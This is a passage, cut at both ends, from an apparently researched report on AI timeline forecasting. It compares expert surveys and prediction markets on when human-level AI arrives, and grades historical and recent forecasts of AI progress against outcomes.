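| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | About 340 at launch | Every mainly non-physical job, better than a professional at the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100; superforecasters' date: 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | About 1,800 | Pass a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam | August 2028 | – |
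| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | About 1,900 | Pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | – |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 wave. The table follows Grace and colleagues, who put the 2023 date 13 years before the 2022 one.)

The first and fifth rows give nearly the same date, 2040 and 2042, for different targets. A machine could work in most professions as well as a typical person and still fail at thousands of individual tasks. The AI Impacts rows are easier to compare. In 2016 respondents expected to wait 45 years for HLMI, and in late 2024 they expected to wait 18, a drop of 27 years over eight years.

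Most of that change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. A 13-year shift in so short a time suggests that many respondents reacted to the same few events, which can make their errors correlated. The 2023 survey also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, so part of the shift could come from asking different people.

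Every revision of the HLMI date since 2016 has moved it earlier, but this is only a weak reason to expect the next survey's date to be earlier too. Forecasters who use their information well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should revise now. Even so, three unbiased revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance.

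Metaculus forecasts for the first general AI system have moved further, from around the 2050s in early 2022 to 2032 by July 2026. That is 15 years earlier than the date LEAP's superforecasters give, although both groups consist of people who forecast as a serious hobby or profession. Different definitions explain some of the gap, since a system could pass every test on the Metaculus list and still do accounting worse than a good human accountant.

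The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and without that assumption the median would be later. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, the chance by 2050 is half that, or 40%, and it would not reach 50% until some years later.

The medians also hide much disagreement. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the 50% dates had a standard deviation of 153 years. The median was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because nobody could name a year before 2012 while a few people named years centuries away. The averages exclude seven people who said the chance would never reach 50%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts to individual experts being unsure and about half to experts disagreeing with each other.

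### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent to one, according to its *FAQ*. The fixed-probabilities version asks how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years version asks how likely HLMI is within a given number of years, such as 10 or 20.

Surveys tend to produce later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when they ask for its probability within a fixed number of years than when they ask for the number of years until that probability reaches a fixed level. Someone who gives 25 years as the point of even odds might give only a 30% chance of HLMI within 25 years, even though a perfectly consistent person would express the same beliefs either way. Asking for a date leads people to imagine HLMI arriving and work out when, whereas asking for a probability lets them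 be cautious by choosing a low number. AI Impacts asks both kinds of question so that neither alone determines the result.

Turning the answers into one date requires another choice. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. When a field is divided, a few answers can move that year by decades. Suppose 51 of 100 experts are certain that HLMI will arrive in 2035, and the other 49 are certain of 2100. The average curve passes 50% in 2035, but if two people switch from 2035 to 2100, it doesn't pass 50% until 2100. Real answers are spread out more evenly, so real surveys are less sensitive to a few answers, but the method still matters. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) is a report devoted to this problem.

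The largest wording effect is the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey between HLMI and the full automation of labor. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the two questions went to different people, so no respondent gave both dates. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and the samples were large, so it is very unlikely that one group happened to be more optimistic.

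Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the respondents' differing answers for tasks and occupations can't both be right. Some respondents may have allowed for slow adoption despite being told not to. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the results, asks whether respondents expect people to build machines that are better at everything and then leave them unused for generations.

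Another possible explanation is that the questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" may make respondents picture a machine that is good at the tasks researchers usually test. The full-automation question follows questions about particular occupations, including AI researcher, which encourages respondents to look for the job that is hardest to automate. Thinking about nurses, judges and priests may lead them to add several decades. If so, many of those who gave dates for HLMI were not really considering every task, and 2047 is a forecast of something easier than HLMI.

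The gap between the HLMI and full automation dates narrowed to 56 years in the 2024 wave, but it is still larger than the 19 years by which the HLMI date has moved since 2016. The wording of the question has therefore changed the forecast more than eight years of progress in AI. The gap is smaller for early dates. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. For someone planning ten years ahead, the surveyed chance is still above 10% on the HLMI question and below 10% on the full automation question.

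### Who counts as an expert

Researchers who train neural networks know a lot about what the networks can do now. It is less clear that they know what human intelligence consists of, or how to forecast. Cremer's interviews included people from other fields, but large surveys mostly invite people who publish in AI.

Forecasts vary with who is asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, organizers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of the 123 who answered said in more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. In 2009, 21 people at a conference devoted to building AGI gave even odds that a machine would do Nobel-quality research by 2045.

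Müller and Bostrom's own result depended heavily on one such group. They polled people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited AI authors. The AGI group had the highest response rate and supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Its median date, 2040, was also the overall median, while the other three groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050.

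People who think a question is foolish may also refuse to answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out whether people who hadn't replied expected HLMI later, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them and got three more responses. All three gave earlier dates than the mean for their group, but three responses are too few to settle the matter, and the averages still don't include Dreyfus's view.

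AI Impacts has done more to limit this kind of bias. It writes to every author it can find from six leading publication venues, pays respondents, and describes the survey only as being about the future of AI progress. About 15% of those contacted in 2023 took part, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit after seeing the questions. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond and expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for that would make the forecast date slightly earlier. AI Impacts also found that people who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median chance of human extinction or similar disaster as everyone else. This makes bias in the risk figures less likely, but it doesn't show that the dates are unbiased.

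The response rate fell to 10% in the 2024 wave. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in the venues the survey draws its names from. Including more of these researchers would add information, because they see new models before anyone else, but it would also add bias, because they tend to own shares in the companies that build those models.

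People at AI laboratories seem to think differently from other experts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more skeptical than laboratory researchers about explosive growth driven by self-improving AI. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of what laboratory leaders were warning about. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel's views with Amodei's prediction in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

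LEAP's AI experts and superforecasters gave similar dates, 2050 and 2047 respectively. Their agreement may just be another result of shared sources rather than independent confirmation, because superforecasters who aren't AI specialists learn about AI largely from what specialists write.

### The panel's scenario question

LEAP also asked its members which of three scenarios the world would most resemble at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. A moderate scenario falls between them. The institute reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

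A critic commenting on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, pointed out that these figures may not be probabilities. The survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality. One expert might answer 23% for "rapid" because they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose it. Another might give the same answer because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will. Only the second expert thinks most of the panel might choose "rapid".

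The critic also objected that the announcement left out the words "best match". Panelists had only three scenarios to choose from, so those who expected even less progress than the slow scenario had to assign their probability to "slow". Without the missing words, a reader could wrongly conclude that the experts had ruled out anything slower. The institute accepted that its wording was inaccurate, and the revised report describes 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert thinks will choose the rapid scenario.

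The panel's AGI date has a milder version of the same problem, because AGI counts as having arrived when most panelists agree that it has. The definition lets them check this by comparing AI with strong professionals, job by job. But it covers every mainly non-physical job, so a panelist could hold out for years over whether a machine is really a better therapist.

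## How AI forecasts of the 1950s to the 2000s fared

We can check the forecasts of AI's founders because the dates they gave passed decades ago, while most of the dates in today's expert surveys are still too far off. The founders also had a definite theory of intelligence, so their record helps show how useful such a theory is for forecasting.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed that ten men spend two months studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College the next summer. They assumed that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals that summer.

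Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the Dartmouth proposal very wrong, because all the tasks it named were much harder than the four men who wrote it thought. Taken literally, though, the proposal forecast only a significant advance. A generous judge could count the program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the workshop, which proved theorems in logic.

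Armstrong and colleagues also think the forecast would have looked reliable in 1955. The organizers had direct experience of what computers could do, and they had divided the problem into parts. Computers were already doing long calculations that only skilled people could do, so it was natural to expect that computers would soon understand sentences, which people find easy. But seeing, walking and talking, which are also easy for people, turned out to be much harder for computers than arithmetic, a pattern researchers now call Moravec's paradox.

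### Four predictions for 1967

In a 1957 talk written with Newell, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints them.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which people had posed in the 1930s |
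| A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | Hard to score, since Simon didn't say which critics or how many |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Did not happen, though ideas from computing influenced psychology |

Simon based these predictions on a few programs. One found proofs in logic, one distinguished the letters O and A, and one played a fair game of checkers. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few", yet claimed that "intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans". He added that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date.

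### Why chess looked close to general intelligence

Newell and Simon thought of intelligence as the manipulation of symbols. In their theory, a problem consists of a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted steps, and thinking means searching for a path from the starting point to the goal. There are usually far too many paths to try them all, so a thinker needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about which steps look promising.

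Chess fits this theory almost perfectly. A short list of pieces and squares describes the position, the rules define every legal move, and the only difficulty is choosing well. If planning a lawsuit or repairing an engine is the same kind of search, a program that chooses well in chess needs only new symbols and rules to do those jobs too. According to a history of the period quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, the young researchers thought that anyone who understood great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". The historians remark that nobody paid attention to all the brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional.

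The theory didn't explain how to turn the world into symbols. The sentences "She dropped the bowling ball on the glass table and it broke" and "She dropped the wine glass on the stone table and it broke" have the same grammar, but "it" is the table in the first and the glass in the second. A program can't work out which without facts about glass, stone and bowling balls, and nobody had a list of all the facts it would need.

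Deep Blue finally broke the supposed link between chess and general intelligence, since chess was all it could do.

### Simon and Minsky on general intelligence

Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. It failed whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985.

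Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs. But Simon meant a comparative advantage, which people can have even if machines can do everything. He was still claiming that machines would be able to do all the work, though not that they would do it more cheaply than people, which the surveys' HLMI also requires. His list of jobs that people would keep, which included manual work in rough surroundings and services that depend on meeting face to face, has proved more accurate.

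Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, his deadline was 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Machines then couldn't hold a sensible conversation or reliably find a cat in a photograph.

Minsky probably never made the even bolder forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. He denied having said it, and other researchers complained that the reporter had invented quotations. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Muehlhauser cites Minsky's later recollection that he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, though the earliest record of Minsky quoting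 that range is from 1981.

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he expected machines to be taking over the hardest scientific problems by 1978, and in 1970 he estimated that an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive in 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 his predicted date moved about 15 years later, and each forecast was for 16 to 24 years ahead.

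Other people in the field were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The second group's period ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and few people would say the first ChatGPT was as intelligent as an adult.

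### Dreyfus, Shannon and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole program in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that AI kept repeating a cycle in which early success led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade for the same reason.

Hubert Dreyfus based his forecasts on a theory of intelligence. People recognize objects without consciously applying rules, and they use context to understand ambiguous sentences. He concluded that a program made of explicit rules works so differently from a person that its success on simple cases is weak evidence that it will succeed on hard ones. Armstrong and colleagues find him "not only often right, but right for the right reasons", which is remarkable for someone with no background in computing.

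But Dreyfus went too far. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers, that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people should consider non-digital machines. Digital computers now play chess better than any human and translate ordinary text well, partly because they learned from examples, which gave them something closer to the unconscious recognition that Dreyfus thought they lacked. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of the day. His evidence supported a claim about those methods, but his claim about digital computers in general failed because it also covered methods that nobody had yet developed.

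Shannon was more careful about this distinction. In 1961 he suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". He imagined a machine in which no component has a simple, easily described job. That fairly describes modern neural networks, which spread knowledge over billions of parameters, although they run on ordinary digital chips. He was also right in 1963, when he said he didn't expect spectacular results from brain-like networks for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

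The British government commissioned its own review from the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who reported in 1973 that AI had fallen far short of its promises. He blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible paths grows so fast that a search that works on a toy problem becomes hopeless on a real one. He thought programs did well only where people had built in a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject, which was also true of the commercial successes of the 1980s. The combinatorial explosion was a serious problem for the programs Lighthill examined, but later Go programs got around it by learning which moves were worth searching.

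According to a history quoted by Muehlhauser, Lighthill's report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Because the report helped slow British research, the slow progress there after 1973 is poor evidence that his forecast was right.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power and assumed that machine intelligence and many other technologies would follow. This reasoning depended little on the idea that intelligence is symbol manipulation.

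Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave each until 2011 to come true. Nine volunteers made 531 judgments of these statements.

| Verdict | Share of judgments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

Armstrong and colleagues add the top two rows to get 42%, which they consider impressive for specific predictions made ten years ahead. Kurzweil's own review counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model of steady exponential growth in computing deserves more trust than his judgment, because he seems to make poor use of feedback.

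The programmer Dan Luu judged Kurzweil's predictions much more harshly. He graded a different list, taken from Wikipedia, and counted only 4 of 59 predictions (7%) as correct, requiring each to be true as written. He also objects to the 42% because the volunteers rated different numbers of statements, with one person rating all 172 and supplying about a third of the judgments. For the 2019 predictions, which another group of volunteers rated later, Luu averaged the ratings for each of 105 statements. Three averages rounded to "true" and 32 to "false".

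A forecaster's percentage of correct predictions depends on how many of the predictions were safe. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 cochlear implants would be widely used and life expectancy would be over a hundred. He was wrong about life expectancy and right about the implants, but anyone who assumed that implant use would not collapse would have been right about them too. Luu finds that Kurzweil's successes were mostly of this kind. A fair test would compare him with someone who predicted that everything would continue much as before.

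### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in a larger collection of 257 AI predictions, which two researchers had found by searching the literature since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

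The forecasts often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95, about a third, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Good's dates all fell in this range. One popular explanation for the range is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In a later version of the data, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI was very close to zero.

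Their most important argument is independent of the database and rests on psychologists' finding that experts judge well when a task repeats often, can be broken into parts and gives quick feedback. A weather forecaster who predicts rain every day for 20 years gets about 7,300 chances to learn from mistakes, while a researcher who predicts AGI in 20 years gets one chance, 20 years later. Even a researcher who knows a great deal about AI may therefore have had no practice at this kind of forecast.

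Experts can partly avoid the problem by breaking a forecast into smaller ones that can be checked sooner. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which needs only work and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take because they have seen similar projects. But forecasters who extend a trend in computing power to a date for AI often don't show that grind will be enough.

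### The error in the database study

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' forecasts looked the same as non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had used a column that seemed to mark experts but recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Kurzweil and Good therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

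AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* sorts the forecasters into four groups by field, and Armstrong charted how far into the future each group's predictions were.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, although the samples are very small. That could be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

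AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries, which left 65 forecasts. People writing before and after 2000 expected similar waits. The exceptions were six forecasts from before 1980, which all gave less than the median wait of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, so the founders seem to have been unusually optimistic. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a forecast in public tend to name a date roughly ten years earlier than similar people do in surveys, so a collection of published forecasts makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

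### How constant the hype was

Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. People usually say that AI researchers have been promising it for 70 years, but after 1973 few experts discussed the possibility that it might arrive within a few decades. The collection contains only three such forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power.

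The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow job. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Companies were excited about products like this rather than a machine that could do everything. Researchers had also learned some caution, and in 1984, near the height of the boom, they warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter".

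Even in the early years, not everyone believed the optimists. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that a properly programmed IBM computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

Muehlhauser asks whether he would have shared the optimism at the time. He thinks he might well have if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have come closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He can't test this, and he already knows how the forecasts turned out.

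### Which habits did better

Luu compared forecasters of technology in general to see what the accurate ones did differently. Of the futurists on a Wikipedia list who made checkable predictions, none was right more than 10% of the time. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as accurate, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who predicted in internal memos much of how the internet would develop.

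The futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, but concluded from this that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. The accurate forecasters knew their subjects in detail and examined their own mistakes. Yegge, for example, graded his forecasts more strictly than Luu did. A clear view of the present also helped. Around 2010, it was already obvious to people inside Google that most successful new applications would be designed for phones first.

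The comparison is uneven. Luu admits that he chose the accurate forecasters from memory, so he may have picked people who were lucky. Yegge mostly made forecasts five to ten years ahead, while some of the futurists looked much further. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets, but largely by betting against other people's extreme claims. This method can't identify a breakthrough before it is nearly certain.

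Few people knew more about computers in the 1960s than Simon and Minsky, yet Dreyfus, who had no training in the field, made the better forecast. This is a problem for the advice to trust people who know the subject. Simon and Minsky understood their own programs, but to estimate how far those programs were from human intelligence, they also had to know what human intelligence involved. Microsoft's leaders had a simpler task, because they were forecasting the near future of products they could examine.

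### Expired forecasts can only be too early

All 15 forecasts in the collection whose dates had passed by 2012 failed. This is weaker evidence that forecasters are too optimistic than it sounds, because the failures amount to a single observation. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every forecast that had expired by then must have been too early.

Suppose that in 1990 a hundred people each predicted a different year for the machine's arrival, from 2001 to 2100, and it arrives in 2050. By the end of 2012, twelve of the predicted years would have passed, and all twelve forecasts would have been too early, even though the group's median was almost exactly right.

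Armstrong and Sotala were also troubled that the failed forecasts closely resembled all the others. AI Impacts replies in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that this resemblance alone would suggest that the older forecasts came from a different distribution. Forecasts that predict a short wait for AI expire first, so if people had always forecast in the same way, the failed forecasts should have shorter waits than the rest. The direct comparison of forecasts from before and after 2000 is better evidence that forecasting habits haven't changed much, which counts somewhat against recent forecasts.

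The collection isn't very diverse either. Muehlhauser traces about 70% of its forecasts to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The early scientists shared a theory of intelligence, so when the theory failed, their forecasts failed together. Their record is good evidence against trusting a date that depends on one untested theory, but much weaker evidence about forecasters who use a different theory or none.

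Chess allows a fairer test because computers have since reached champion level, so a forecast can prove either too early or too late. Simon's date was 30 years too early. A forecast in 1957 that a computer champion was 60 years away would have been 20 years too late.

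## How AI forecasts made since 2016 have fared

Since 2016, forecasters have made hundreds of AI predictions with numbers, deadlines and agreed tests. Most covered only the next few years, so many of the deadlines have passed. Unlike the predicted dates for human-level AI that have passed, these forecasts could either overestimate or underestimate progress.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had four stages over four months, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

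The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that have known answers. Four of these were about AI benchmarks, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
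| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four came from better language models, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

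The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

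### From 7% to 50% in a year

Progress on the MATH benchmark had surprised forecasters before the tournament. In August 2021, when the best score was 6.9%, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley held a contest to predict future scores. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. On June 30, 2022, the day the first forecast came due, Google announced a score of 50.3%. Google had trained a language model on mathematical writing, had it write out its working, and taken the most common answer from many attempts.

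The contest's forecasters overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand small, deliberate changes to pictures. They expected a score of 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%. Sarma and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the contest's second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. The median forecast for 2023 on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, but the result was 69.6%. In *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the best score by the end of 2024. Their final forecast was 95%, and the best score was 94.8%. This forecast deserves little credit because users could revise it until the question closed on January 1, 2025.

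### Milestones from the researcher surveys

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by June 2023. By his grading, AI could write the essay in 2023, the year of the median forecast.

Eleven of the 32 milestones had a median date of 2023 or earlier. AI had reached five of them, close to the half expected if the forecasts were well calibrated. Those it had not reached included laundry and the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds. AI had also reached six other milestones early, five of which involved language or code.

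The median forecasts from 2016 put fifteen milestones in 2026, providing a rare test of ten-year forecasts. AI had reached six of those milestones by June 2023. The other nine include assembling any Lego set, beating the best runners over five kilometers and composing a Top 40 song. If the forecasts were well calibrated, AI would reach about seven or eight of the fifteen by the end of 2026, so the group's forecasts looked reasonable even though they were often wrong about individual tasks.

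The 2022 survey's forecasts fared much worse. Alexander counts nine milestones that AI reached before the new median dates and none that it reached late, though none could have been late because every new median was 2024 or later. But eight of the nine came so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. AI had reached some of them before the survey began. For example, it had beaten top poker professionals in 2019, yet the median date for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey closed, though researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

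Alexander suspects that people name a wait that sounds reasonable when asked. If they always named the same wait, their predicted dates would have been six years later in 2022 than in 2016. The median shift was three years, so the habit may explain part of the error. Researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the order in which AI solved the tasks.

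### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress through December 2025. Epoch AI analyzed answers from 421 respondents, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Most were early in their careers, and many had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, so they are a poor sample of AI researchers.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
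|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after OpenAI announced o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
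| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. OpenAI had measured o3's score at 24%, while Epoch AI, which measured the final result, had scored it at only 18.7%.

Some respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low had expected companies not to publicize high scores that might make their models look dangerous. Others thought the tasks would be hard but didn't extend the existing trend. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, which may have been due to flaws in the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them,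 or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those tests could have limited even a flawless programmer to around 84%, though OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores.

More than a hundred respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the starting figure, which was too low because it included an old number for OpenAI. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

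The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for model autonomy, and 30% that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high. All three happened, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

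### The expert panel's programming question

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 then reached 33%, so AI matched the 2030 forecast more than four years early. The problems change over time, but the institute says the best score for 2026 will be at least 33%.

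The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems in total.

### Scenarios for the rest of the decade

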